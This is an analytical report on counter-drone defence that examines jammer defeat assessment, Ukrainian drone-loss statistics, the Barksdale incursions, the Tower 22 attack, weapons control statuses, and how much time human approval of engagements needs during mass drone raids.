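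The 9% also depends on how well the jammer works. If it stopped only 30% of drones, about 34% of those marked as defeated would still be coming, even though the software was no worse at reading the signs. Attackers are trying to make jamming less effective. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) lists new 16-element antennas that resist Ukrainian jamming among the reasons Russian drones were hitting more often. A crew that learned to trust the "defeated" mark against older drones might not realise that it had become less reliable.

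If the software also required a camera check, with the same error rates as the first sign and independent errors, only about 2% of the drones it marked as defeated would still be coming. But it would also fail to mark 13 drones that jamming had stopped, up from seven, so the gun would get more needless targets. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a hill that hides a drone from the radar may hide it from the camera too.

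Whether to shoot at a marked drone depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Firing once at each of the 69 would stop the six that are still coming, if every shot hit. That is 11.5 shots for each drone stopped, so firing makes sense only if letting one through would be more than 11.5 times as bad as using a shot. A burst from a gun easily meets that test when an explosive drone is heading towards a power station. An interceptor might not, especially if the crew has only a few left and other drones are coming. Over a base in peacetime, where the drone may belong to a hobbyist and stray rounds could land on a road, the needless shots might do more harm than the missed drones.

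A wrong "defeated" mark can also keep the decision about whether to fire from reaching a person. If a layered defence requests approval only before firing the gun, the approval step could prevent some of the needless shots at the seven drones that jamming has already stopped, but nobody would get a request about the six drones wrongly marked as defeated. One partial remedy would be to keep every jammed drone on the screen as "probably defeated" until someone sees it land or leave.

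### The March 2026 test guidelines

A buyer can't estimate these error rates if every manufacturer tests its jammer differently. In March 2026, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 issued standard guidelines for testing counter-drone equipment. The guidelines set baseline criteria for "repeatable" tests, so that results don't end up in "disparate silos of unknown provenance and inconsistent quality" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The task force first released only a summary, then published the full unclassified version, according to the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria*.

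The first trial to use the guidelines was Project Flytrap 5.0, a multinational exercise in Lithuania in spring 2026 that assessed more than 20 systems. An Army technical team helped collect instrument data, which the assessment combined with soldiers' opinions of the equipment (Scher, 2026, *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment*). All the armed services and other agencies in the task force have access to the results.

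Both kinds of evidence are useful, but only the instruments can show whether a jammed drone was really defeated, because a soldier who wrongly believes the jammer worked will report a success. Testers fly the drone themselves, so they can put a recorder on board and find out afterwards when its control link failed, where it went and whether it could still have reached its target. They could fill in all four cells of the table above with measured numbers by comparing this record with what the defender's screen showed at each moment.

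Neither the Department of War's announcement nor Scher's account of the exercise specifies what counts as a defeat, and the choice could change a jammer's score considerably. If a drone hovers for 30 seconds under jamming and then resumes its attack using its own navigation, a 20-second test would record a defeat, but a one-minute test would record a failure. A fair definition would state the drone's mission and how long the drone must stay out of action. It would also distinguish cutting the control link from stopping the drone.

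The choice of targets matters just as much, because a jammer that stops nearly all ordinary piloted quadcopters in a test might still do badly against drones that follow stored routes. Testers should also make some runs with the jammer secretly switched off. If the software still marked some drones as defeated, the testers would know it was reacting to ordinary turns and lost signals.

A test range can't reproduce every drone that might appear over a base, so the military also needs to learn from real incidents, but it records them poorly. In *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*, Vincent (2026) reports that service members deployed as recently as 2025 logged drone sightings in a spreadsheet and turned them into a daily slide for their commander. Air Mobility Command, the Air Force's transport arm, used to send its detections to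 an agency and wait two months for a PowerPoint analysis that was already out of date.

This description comes from the chief executive of Base Operations, which is building replacement software under an Air Force contract, so she has an interest in making the old method look bad. Even so, a list of sightings is a poor way to judge a jammer without a record of when the jamming started and what the drone did next.

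### Ukraine's "lost" drones

Ukraine has far more experience of jamming attack drones than any test range could provide. For years its Air Force has published counts after Russian drone raids, many of which include drones it calls "locationally lost". In OBOZ.UA's *Locationally lost drone* (2024), Air Force spokesman Ilia Yevlash explained that such a drone may have been jammed, been badly built or run out of fuel. He described it as "just a dot on the radar that eventually disappears". Many fall into fields or water, where finding them can take time.

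The category therefore describes what the defenders know about the drone, and the stated cause is often a guess. OBOZ.UA attributes the 41 drones lost in a raid on 29 November 2024 to "active countermeasures", although Yevlash had just given two other possible causes.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, was similarly confident. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* (2024) reports its finding that electronic warfare accounted for 23 of 105 drones on 2 October 2024 and 50 of 110 on the night of 1 December. Better Ukrainian jamming could explain the rise from 22% to 45% in two months. But Russia was also sending cheap decoys to exhaust the defenders, and if it sent more of them, or built them worse, more would have disappeared without being jammed. Jamming probably caused many of the losses, but these totals can't show how many.

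The published figures have also changed format, which makes it harder to follow one category over time:

| Period | Launched | Shot down | Lost or suppressed | Recorded hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 78 | 23 | – |
| 29 November 2024 | 132 | 88 | 41 | – |
| 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | 52 | 50 | – |
| 1 March–12 May 2025 | 7,974 | At least 4,188 | 2,785 | 999 |
| 23–24 February 2026 | 133 | 111, including suppressed | Not given separately | 19 |
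| 2–3 March 2026 | 136 | 127, including suppressed | Not given separately | 5 |

The 2025 row comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025), which lists lost drones separately from those that Ukraine shot down or otherwise brought down. The defence stopped about 53% of the drones if only the second group counts as successes, and 87% if the lost drones count too. More than a third of the drones in those ten weeks were lost for reasons the defenders could not confidently explain.

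By January 2026, the same institute's main table no longer distinguished lost drones from intercepted ones. Anokhin lists 4,245 "interceptions" for December 2025, which is exactly the 5,131 drones launched minus the 886 that hit, so a drone that ran out of fuel over an empty field would count as intercepted. His table treats the earlier months of 2025 the same way, so drones that the institute had called lost in the spring are now counted as interceptions.

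Ukraine's Air Force now also combines downed and suppressed drones in one total. ArmyInform's *Air Force* (2026) gives 111 drones "shot down or suppressed" out of 133 on the night of 23 February, along with 19 hits. That leaves three drones, and several were still in the air when the Air Force published the count. A week later it reported 127 out of 136 and five hits, according to ArmyInform's *127 enemy drones out of 136 were shot down/suppressed overnight* (2026). Readers can't work out the jammers' contribution from either total.

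Some analysts start from the number of hits instead. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* puts the hit rate for Shahed drones at between 15% and 20%. This is a better measure of the whole defence, because a drone that crashes into a power station leaves more evidence than one that vanishes. The rate still depends on whether the analyst counts decoys. The hits Anokhin reports for December come to 17% of everything launched, but 29% of the roughly 3,000 drones that were meant to strike something. A gun crew also can't use a hit rate to judge whether the drone in front of it has stopped responding to its pilot.

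The word "suppressed" causes a similar problem near the front line. Electronic warfare operators in one Ukrainian regiment reported suppressing 696 drones in 19 days, but Euromaidan Press ran the headline *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days*. The difference may be small in this case, because 646 of the drones were first-person-view drones, and cutting the link close to the target usually ruins their attack. A Shahed on a stored route can still be dangerous after losing its satellite signal.

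A drone that disappears from one radar screen may also have just left the area. Pavlo Yelizarov, the Air Force's deputy commander, admitted that drones could drop out of the statistics if they crossed a region without striking it. The attitude, he said, was "thank God, no one will blame us in the morning". According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026), the Air Force now counts how many drones enter and leave each region. That should catch some drones that one region has written off and the next has to deal with, but it won't establish why a drone vanished in between. Some jammed drones have flown out of Ukraine into neighbouring countries, as a later section describes.

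### Jamming and the drones over Barksdale

In March 2026, drones repeatedly flew over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, which houses B-52 bombers. On 9 March the base's leaders ordered people to shelter in place, then lifted the order the same morning. More drones came that week. *'Multiple waves' of unauthorized drones recently spotted* (Margolin and Katersky, 2026) quotes a confidential briefing document dated 15 March that describes waves of 12 to 15 drones over the flight line and other sensitive areas. The flights lasted around four hours a day, with none on 13 or 14 March. According to the document, the drones showed "non-commercial signal characteristics, long-range control links and resistance to jamming".

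The last phrase is the main public evidence about jamming at Barksdale, and it could mean at least two things. Someone may have tried to jam the drones and seen them keep flying, or analysts may have studied the drones' radio signals and concluded that the signals would be hard to jam, for instance because they kept changing frequency. The published quotations don't make clear which happened, or who would have done the jamming. The 2nd Bomb Wing, which is based there, declined to tell Air & Space Forces Magazine whether it had used any weapon against the drones, kinetic or otherwise.

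Air Force Global Strike Command's official statement, *FACT CHECK*, refers to "inaccurate and incomplete reporting" but does not identify an error. It confirms several incursions that varied in length and number of drones, and does not mention jamming.

Even if someone did jam the drones, their continued flight would not prove that the jammer had failed to cut the control links, because the drones could have followed stored routes after losing contact with their pilots. In that case, the jammer would have worked as designed without protecting the base. The pilots would have known immediately whether they had lost control, so they could judge the jamming better than the defenders could. This matters because the document suggests, based on the drones' lights, that the operators "may be testing security responses".

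Altman (2026), in *U.S. Battled Drone Incursions Over Key Bases At Home*, treats the Barksdale incident as separate from the one described earlier, in which Northern Command's fly-away kit jammed drones over an unnamed base, because the earlier-described incident happened in February. News reports can easily confuse the two. Northern Command counted the drones in the February incident as defeated but published no evidence of what they did after the jamming began. If they left, they might have been leaving anyway. Any jammer switched on near the end of a four-hour drone flight will look effective, even if it does nothing.

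The same doubt applies to General Guillot's figure that his forces now defeat about a quarter of the drones they detect, because he did not tell the senators what he counts as a defeat. Northern Command has a reasonable argument for keeping some of this secret, since intruders could use details of its equipment to evade detection or jamming. But without naming a base or a jammer, it could tell Congress how many drones crashed, landed, turned away or disappeared.

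A crew at a base like Barksdale would also have to decide what to infer about a drone's purpose when jamming fails. A control-link jammer would not stop a drone flying a stored route, whether it belonged to a careless surveyor or an attacker. If the software treated resistance to jamming as proof of hostile intent, it could recommend shooting down the surveyor's drone only because it was on autopilot.

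## The attack on Tower 22: weapons status, zones and advance permission

Software that recommends shooting at any drone that resists jamming is applying a rule that someone wrote before the drone appeared. Armies write many rules like this to save time. A commander decides in advance how sure a crew must be about a target, where it may fire and who may give the order, so the crew has less to decide when a drone is a minute away.

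On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. The base's radar had picked up an unknown object about four minutes earlier. Whether better advance permission would have saved the soldiers depends on what the crew saw, what weapons it had and what it was allowed to do.

### Free, tight and hold

A weapons control status is a standing order about when air-defence crews may fire. The US Army's 2023 counter-drone manual defines three:

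| Status | Drone identified as hostile | Unidentified drone | Drone identified as friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire | No |
| Weapons tight | May fire | No | No |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a higher authority's order | Only in self-defence or on a higher authority's order | No |

The Army issued a new edition of its counter-drone manual in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations*, but the terms weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold are long established, and NATO forces use them too. The main difference between free and tight is that crews may fire on an unidentified drone only under weapons free. A commander can set a separate status for each type of weapon, block of airspace or type of aircraft, so a base could be weapons free for small drones and weapons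 hold for helicopters.

Under weapons free, a person may still decide on every shot but needs less evidence to fire. Pre-authorization goes further when a commander applies it to software, because the gun can then fire at anything that meets the conditions without further human approval.

Crews keep the right of self-defence under every weapons status. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) adds that this right "may or may not extend to defense of others", depending on the unit's instructions. The US standing rules of engagement allow self-defence in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or anyone they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" need not mean "immediate". A drone diving on a barracks is a hostile act, but by then crews usually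 cannot stop it. They therefore mostly have to judge intent, from little more than a drone's course, speed and height.

Someone also has to have the authority to make that judgement. The US Air Force advises delegating it to the lowest practical level. The US Army agrees that a unit can delegate it, but warns commanders to weigh the quicker response against the risk of shooting down friendly drones.

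### Zones

A crew can identify a drone in two ways. Positive identification relies on evidence from the drone itself, such as its appearance on camera or its reply to an electronic query. Procedural identification relies on the drone's location, altitude and direction, and on when it is flying. The US Army prefers positive identification but expects crews to combine the two, partly because both sides may fly the same model and many friendly drones lack the equipment to answer a query.

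Zones make procedural identification possible. A base defense zone is the airspace around an air base within reach of the base's short-range weapons. It has its own procedures for entering, leaving and proving identity, so an aircraft that ignores them attracts suspicion. These procedures protect harmless aircraft only if their pilots know about the zone. A later section describes the same problem with a flight restriction near the border lasers.

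### Three rings around a base

Suppose a commander divides the airspace around a base into three rings. The distances are invented, and the speeds are those of the quadcopter and Shahed-class drone used earlier.

| Ring | Distance from base | Rule | Time to cross at 45 mph | Time to cross at 140 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 4 to 2 km | Jammer starts automatically against any drone not identified as friendly | 100 seconds | 32 seconds |
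| Middle | 2 km to 500 m | Operator approves each interceptor, under weapons tight | 75 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Inner | Under 500 m | Gun fires automatically at anything not identified as friendly that is low, faster than 20 mph and heading for the base | 25 seconds | 8 seconds |

The commander turns on the inner rule only when an attack is imminent or under way, and a supervisor can stop the gun. Restricting the rule to those times also helps the gun qualify for the Pentagon directive's exemption for defense against time-critical and saturation attacks.

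A hostile drone approaches at 45 miles per hour on a stored route. The jammer has no effect because the drone has no control link to cut. The operator then has 75 seconds to look at the camera picture, decide that the drone is hostile and send an interceptor. If the interceptor misses, the gun fires. If the drone is flying at 140 miles per hour and the operator takes ten seconds to decide, the interceptor has only 14 seconds to reach the drone before it enters the inner ring.

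A friendly drone is returning from a patrol, but its identification equipment has failed, as the British Tornado's probably did in 2003. The jammer cuts its link to its pilot, so it flies back to its launch point, the base. The jamming has made it look more like an attacker, because it now ignores its pilot and heads straight for the defenders. In the middle ring, an operator who knows that a patrol is due back can refuse to launch an interceptor, but the gun will still fire at 500 metres unless the system also applies that refusal in the inner ring. If the operator is busy and never answers, the inner rule allows the gun to fire.

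A hobbyist's drone strays into the outer ring, and the jammer cuts its link. It may land harmlessly, or it may fly home. If its pilot is standing on the far side of the base, the route home could take it directly over the gun. The operator has no evidence that the drone is hostile, so cannot approve an interceptor under weapons tight. But at 30 miles per hour it meets the rule for the inner ring, and the gun shoots it down. The gun would not fire if the drone stopped to hover and film, because it would be below the rule's minimum speed, but for the same reason it would not fire on an attacking drone hovering to drop a grenade.

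The automatic jammer therefore affects decisions that the commander has assigned to a person or to a much stricter rule. It can push a harmless drone towards the gun and stop its pilot from turning it around. A commander who wants both automatic jamming and a pre-authorized gun has to plan them together, for instance by barring the gun from firing on any drone that was flying away from the base when the jamming started.

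### The "duck test" at US bases

In late 2023, Iranian-backed militias began attacking US bases in the Middle East with drones, and troops had to choose between making certain of a target and engaging it quickly. According to *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, the procedure at al-Tanf, a US base in Syria, required defenders to see a drone before engaging it. This took too long, and the first of two drones hit the base in October. One soldier told Pettyjohn and Campbell that if you "wait to see" the drone on camera, you would "see it all the way to the crash".

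The brigade defending many of these bases then switched to procedural identification. Crews could treat an object as hostile if it was somewhere US aircraft were not supposed to be, flew at the speed and height of known attack drones, and headed for the base. Pettyjohn and Campbell call this the "duck test". It required less evidence, but people still made every decision, taking between 30 seconds and two minutes. They spent some of that time working through the software, which could require as many as 14 menus and clicks before an interceptor launched.

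Between 18 October 2023 and 7 February 2024, the brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones fired at the eight bases it protected. The duck test probably helped, but so did extra training and, at one base, radars with three times the usual range. The attacks were also small, mostly one or two drones at a time. These figures cover only hostile drones, so they do not show how often the looser standard endangered friendly ones.

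Attackers can also learn the rule. The militias programmed some drones to fly along the corridors set aside for US aircraft, where the duck test was least likely to catch them.

### What happened at Tower 22

The fullest public account comes from The Washington Post (2025), which obtained the Army's investigation report on the attack. The report is more than 4,500 pages long, but the Army withheld over half of it.

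About 350 troops lived at Tower 22, near Jordan's borders with Syria and Iraq. Just after 4 a.m., the base received a warning that a militia-linked channel on the messaging app Telegram had discussed a drone attack. The second-in-command told the night crew to "stay vigilant". At 5:30 the crew was watching a US drone finish a surveillance flight. A minute later, an unknown object approaching from the south appeared on the screen while the crew and the base's powerful camera followed the friendly drone in to land. Nobody had told the base to take cover when the attack drone exploded at 5:35, killing three people and wounding more than 70.

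Officials gave different explanations at first. Flying's *Report Cites Drone Mix-Up in Attack That Killed 3 Soldiers* reports the early account that the defenders mistook the attacker for the returning US drone. Preliminary findings then suggested that the attacker had flown too low for the base to detect, according to an article reposted by UAS Vision. The final investigation contradicted both accounts, finding that the radar detected the drone but the crew failed "to interrogate or assess" it. Pettyjohn and Campbell quote the reasons given in the investigation report: the object was "too far away", "moving too slowly" or "possibly birds or trash".

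Crew members told investigators that they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects that they took to be birds or too distant to matter. One of those objects may have been the drone. On this evidence, the friendly drone probably distracted the crew, but they probably did not mistake the attacking drone for it. The Washington Post reports that the militia may have timed the attack to coincide with the friendly drone's landing.

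Investigators found only electronic defences at Tower 22. Four months before the attack, Army Central, the headquarters for Army operations in the region, had refused a request for a system that could shoot drones down. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it for training. Army Central also refused a request for a better radar. The Intercept (2024) cites an Associated Press report that the base had Coyote interceptors, though the Army had not confirmed this. The investigation is the stronger evidence, so there was probably no hard-kill system at the base. The nearest known one was at al-Tanf, 13 miles away, where defenders shot down another drone later that day.

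It is uncertain whether jamming could have worked. The drone was a Shahed-101, and Pettyjohn and Campbell report that the militias' Iranian-made drones followed stored routes using inertial navigation, which made them immune to jamming. If this one did the same, the crew could not have stopped it, whatever permission they had. But four minutes is twice the longest time that crews at other bases had to complete an engagement, and it was long enough for many people to reach the bunkers.

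An enlisted leader, rather than an officer, was in charge of the night shift, and investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The crew may have had more or less authority on paper than it believed. No public account appears to give the weapons control status that morning, identify who could order an engagement or state whether the jammers were on and could start automatically.

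Tower 22 is therefore poor evidence that a slow approval step leads to deaths. The response failed before that step, because nobody identified the object as a threat and the crew could not tell from the radars whether it was a drone. Firing a pre-authorized gun would also have required that identification, unless the authorization covered any unknown object approaching the base.

The Army later cut night shifts from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders to the base and added training. The public knows even less about some later attacks. A drone killed six US soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, and Senator Baldwin was still pressing for the investigation's release in August (letter from Baldwin's office, 2026). Iranian missiles and drones killed two more US troops in Jordan on 17 July (Simkins, 2026).

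### Earlier control or less control?

Advance permission can reasonably count as human control. A commander who writes the rule a day earlier can study maps and flight schedules, consult a lawyer and ask what else might fly through the zone. An operator with ten seconds can do none of this and may accept what the software recommends. Under the British policy described earlier, limits set in advance also count as human involvement.

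Giving people permission in advance can also make them act sooner. Pettyjohn and Campbell credit part of the brigade's success to its commander, Colonel Scott Wence, who let junior officers decide how to respond to drones and required them to train for it. The night crew at Tower 22 seems to have lacked the confidence to act.

The objection is that the commander approves a description and never sees the drone that the gun destroys. The description may fit something unexpected, such as a patrol drone returning late with broken equipment. *Countering Swarms* (Bell, 2022) cites a warning from an originator of the Pentagon's autonomy policy that nobody would be there to step in or fix mistakes while a fully autonomous weapon was operating. A supervised gun does have someone there, but in the three-ring example that person may have only eight seconds to step in.

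Bell also argues that base-protection troops trained for ground threats do not know enough about air defence to avoid hitting friendly aircraft. This is a reason to let specialists write the rules beforehand, but it also raises doubt that the supervisor would notice when a rule was about to cause a mistake.

Advance permission gives a commander real control if the commander can foresee what the gun will hit, which depends largely on how narrow the permission is. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended limits on targets, duration and area for autonomous weapons generally. As a hypothetical example of how much these limits can matter, suppose that people fly 32 harmless drones a day, each for a few minutes, at spots spread evenly within four kilometres of a base.

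| Permission to fire at | Harmless drones it would cover |
|---|---|
| Any drone within 4 km, all day | 32 a day |
| Any drone within 500 m, all day | 1 every 2 days |
| Any drone within 500 m, for one hour | 1 in 48 such hours |
| The same, but only if low, fast and heading for the base (assumed to fit one harmless drone in ten) | 1 in 480 such hours |

A commander who grants the first permission gives up any useful control, knowing that the gun will hit harmless drones every day but not which ones. A commander who grants the last can reasonably expect the gun to hit only attackers.

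However, friendly drones return to the base, so shrinking the zone around it does little to protect them, and they may be low, fast and heading for the base as they arrive. The commander has to protect them another way, for instance by suspending the gun's permission whenever one is due to land. At Tower 22, that would have suspended the permission when the attack came. Keeping the permission but excluding a landing corridor would have the same weakness if the attackers knew where the corridor was. During a landing, then, a person or a second camera has to watch the rest of the sky.

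Narrow rules also do not cover every attacker, which is a reason to leave commanders some discretion. A December 2025 policy for bases inside the United States lets commanders extend their defences beyond the fence and avoids "overly prescriptive engagement criteria", according to C-UAS Hub's *Fact Sheet*. The Department of War's *Fact Sheet C-UAS Policy in the US Homeland* says commanders had 60 days to write procedures for their own bases. How much control people keep will depend on those procedures, including how long each permission lasts and who can cancel it.

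Advance permission can be much broader when a mistake does little harm. At Tower 22, the most useful advance permission would have been for an alarm that sounded before anyone decided the object was hostile. It could not have sounded for every radar contact, because older radars in the region showed dozens of false tracks and the troops would soon have ignored it. But if the radar had held the track, an alarm set to sound after an unknown object had flown towards the base for 30 seconds would have given the troops about three and a half minutes to reach the bunkers.

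## Mass drone raids on Ukraine: the approval step under volume

The crew at Tower 22 had about four minutes to deal with one attacking drone. Russia has launched more than 900 drones at Ukraine in a day. A defence that has time to get a person's approval to engage one drone may not have time to get it for the twentieth. The number of drones for which there is time depends mostly on how long the other steps in each engagement take.

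### A time budget for one operator

Suppose drones fly towards a base at 50 metres per second (112 miles per hour) and the radar first tracks them at five kilometres. They reach the base 100 seconds later. The times below are invented.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Classify the drones | 20 seconds |
| Jam them | 15 seconds |
| Check whether jamming worked | 15 seconds |
| Fly interceptors to them | 30 seconds |
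| Left for approval | 20 seconds |

If the operator needs five seconds for each decision, 20 seconds is enough for four drones. Assume for now that the sensors, jammer and interceptors can handle any number of drones at once. The fifth drone then gets through only because the operator ran out of time. In general, the number of drones that operators can clear, rounded down, is:

operators × (detection distance ÷ drone speed − time for the other steps) ÷ time per approval

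Changing one thing at a time gives quite different results:

| Change to the example | Time for approval | Drones cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 4 |
| Skip jamming and checking | 50 seconds | 10 |
| Three operators instead of one | 20 seconds each | 12 |
| Approve groups of five, at ten seconds a group | 20 seconds | 10 |
| Track the drones from ten kilometres | 120 seconds | 24 |
| Drones fly at 103 metres per second | None (31 seconds short) | 0 |

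Earlier detection helps most. Doubling the detection distance gives the operator six times as long to approve, because the other steps still take 80 seconds and all the extra time goes to approval. Adding operators helps in proportion to their number, as long as they don't review the same drones. With group approval, the operator spends two seconds on each drone instead of five.

Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* (2026) gives a speed range of 370 to 500 kilometres per hour for Russia's jet-powered Shaheds, and the last row uses the lower figure. At that speed, a drone covers the five kilometres in 49 seconds, which would leave no time for an approval even if the crew skipped the jammer. Tracking it from ten kilometres would leave 17 seconds, enough for three approvals. At 500 kilometres per hour, a drone tracked from ten kilometres would still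 arrive eight seconds too soon.

### When jamming first saves approvals

Skipping the jammer saves 30 seconds, which gives the operator time for six more approvals and seems to more than double the number they can give. But it also sends every drone to the operator. If there are more drones than the operator can clear either way, jamming first is better whenever it would stop more than six of them.

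There is also a third option. The operator can start approving while the jammer is still working, on the condition that an interceptor launches only if the jamming fails. Suppose 20 drones arrive together and jamming stops 70% of them, as in the earlier example about defeat assessment:

| Method | Stopped by jamming | Approvals possible | Left with no approved shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam, check, then approve | 14 | 4 | 2 |
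| Skip the jammer | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Approve during jamming and after | 14 | 10 | Fewer than 1, on average |

In the last row, the operator approves engaging six drones before the result of jamming is known. Jamming should stop about ten of the other 14, and the operator has time to approve engaging four more. This assumes the system correctly identifies which drones jamming has stopped. Some drones would get through if the system wrongly marked them "defeated", as described earlier.

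Jamming first loses its advantage if the jammer doesn't work. Against drones that need neither a radio link nor satellite signals, it would use up 30 seconds without stopping them, so a crew that can recognise such drones should go straight to the interceptor.

### The largest raids

On 24 March 2026, Ukraine's Air Force counted 948 drones in 24 hours and reported downing or damaging 906 of them, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches record 948 drones at Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026). Of the 948 drones, 556 came between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m.

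An even larger raid followed in May. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian Defence Ministry data indicates Ukraine launched record number of drones* (2026) gives an Air Force count of 892 by the evening of 13 May, and the attack continued overnight. Kyiv Post's *Russia Hits Ukraine With Record 1,400+ Drones Amid Renewed Peace Push* puts the 24-hour total at nearly 1,500, in two waves of about 750 and 650. In June, Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026) still gave Russia's single-day record as 948, perhaps because it split the May raid across two days.

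Human approval is feasible at these totals if the drones are spread over time. At five seconds each, approving engagements against 556 drones takes one person 46 minutes, and the daytime raid in March lasted nine hours. On average, Russia launched one drone a minute against the whole country. Approval becomes difficult when 20 or 30 drones reach the same town together, which national totals don't show.

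Most of the drones that Ukraine stops are smaller ones near the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces "neutralized" more than 43,000 of these in October, or about 1,400 a day. Approving each one would have taken people about 60 hours in total over the month, spread along the entire front line.

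### Speed did more damage than numbers

The published figures show no drop in the share of drones Ukraine stops during larger raids. A drop would be expected if approval were breaking down under volume. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation that tracks the raids, counted 6,583 long-range drones in April and found that Ukraine stopped 89%. It put the share at 93% to 96% in the big waves of 15 June, 2 July and 6 July.

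Four raids for which the Air Force gave detailed counts follow the same pattern. *рф атакувала Україну 117 дронами* (2026) and *росія атакувала Україну 162 дронами* (2026), both from the Ukrainian news agency UNN (УНН), cover the two smaller raids. *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026), from The New Voice of Ukraine, covers the raid of 1 November.

| Raid in 2026 | Launched | Jet-powered | Stopped | Share stopped |
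|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March, 24 hours | 948 | Not given | 906 | 96% |
| 1 November | 433 | 64 | 371, with over 40 still flying | 86% so far |
| 13 November | 117 | 63 | 80 | 68% |
| 28 November | 162 | 74 | 141 | 87% |

The 13 November raid was an eighth the size of the March raid, yet 37 drones were unaccounted for, compared with 42 in March. More than half of the November drones had jet engines.

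Four raids are a small sample, and some drones may still have been in the air when the Air Force published its counts. Larger raids may also include more decoys or target better-defended cities, either of which would, for reasons unrelated to approval, raise the share stopped. The "stopped" figures include jammed and lost drones.

The monthly totals show the same pattern, though. Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said on television that Russia launched over 4,000 jet drones and over 4,700 ordinary ones in October, according to 24 Канал's *У Повітряних силах вражені кількістю запущених Росією дронів і ракет упродовж жовтня* (2026). The defence ministry counts 2,688 interceptions of jet-powered Shahed-238s and 4,455 of propeller-driven drones and decoys. If the categories match, Ukraine stopped at most 67% of the jets and at most 95% of the rest, and jets made up a little under half of the launches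 but about five-sixths of the drones that got through.

The categories may not match exactly. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives a total for the same month that is more than 2,000 below the ministry's count, possibly because it leaves out decoys. But the gap between jets and other drones is probably too large for definitions to explain.

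Russia made this change quickly. In November, Ukraine's defence minister told NATO parliamentarians that Russia had launched fewer than 300 jet drones a month at the start of 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Понад 4 тисячі дронів і 153 ракети* (2026).

A fast drone leaves less time for approval, but it also outruns many interceptors, so the drop in Ukraine's success against jets doesn't by itself show which problem matters more. *A war of drones*, by the Ukrainian data journalists Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), blames the interceptors. It criticises Ukraine's leaders for failing to foresee the jets and calls for mass production of faster interceptors, but does not mention slow permission. Ukraine has had some success without solving the production problem. An aviation expert told The New Voice of Ukraine that the defence shot down more than 82% of the jets on 7 October (*Ukraine intercepts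 record 82% of Russian jet drones in latest attacks*, 2026).

### Many crews with a few targets each

The time budget is for one operator defending one place, but Ukraine divides the work among fighter and helicopter crews, surface-to-air missile units, mobile fire groups, interceptor-drone operators and electronic warfare teams. Mobile fire groups are small crews, often with machine guns on pickup trucks, that drive to positions along a drone's likely route. The defence ministry lists these forces but does not publish how many drones each one stopped in October, so its totals don't show how many of the drones required a decision to shoot.

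Spreading out the crews lets many people decide at the same time, because each crew has to decide only about the drones within its reach. It also means that a drone that gets past one crew can meet another. At 50 metres per second, a drone takes 100 minutes to fly 300 kilometres, so the crews together have 100 minutes to stop it rather than 100 seconds. If each drone passes six crews along the way and each crew has an even chance of stopping it, only about 2% of the drones will reach their targets.

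If 40 drones fly in a loose stream and each crew can deal with four, ten crews along the route can make one approval decision on each drone, provided they don't choose the same targets. That requires either a shared picture or a division of the sky agreed beforehand. A jet-powered drone flying at 500 kilometres per hour covers the 300 kilometres in 36 minutes, so each crew has about a third as long to act as it would against the slower drone.

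A machine-gun crew may have almost no separate approval step. The gunner or a commander beside the gun sees the drone, and the crew fires under a standing order. This avoids the delay of requesting approval, but the person who decides may know only what is visible from the gun's position. A distant command post would have a wider view but take longer to reply.

Quick decisions are easier in Ukraine because the country closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, leaving almost nothing harmless flying at night along known attack routes. During a raid, nearly every long-range drone heading inwards is an enemy one, so the operator's check matters much less than at the peacetime base in the earlier example. A base in Louisiana that used Ukraine's methods would shoot down many hobbyists' drones.

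However, friendly drones also fly over Ukraine. Moscow counted 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one overnight attack in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026). Those drones have to cross Ukrainian territory first, so on some nights crews may have more friendly long-range drones than hostile ones overhead. Direction of flight distinguishes most of them, since the friendly ones are heading toward Russia. That rule would fail for a Ukrainian drone that turned back with a fault, much as it did for the returning patrol drone in the three-ring example.

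### Turrets and interceptors that steer themselves

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in an autumn 2026 headline that private air defence groups, which businesses set up to protect their own sites, had destroyed more than 60 targets with automated turrets. It is unclear from the headline whether software finds the drone and aims the gun while a person fires it from a shelter, or whether the turret also fires by itself.

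Even if every turret fired by itself, these 60 kills would be a small part of Ukraine's defence against the large raids. They equal less than 1% of the long-range drones and decoys that the ministry counts as intercepted in October alone.

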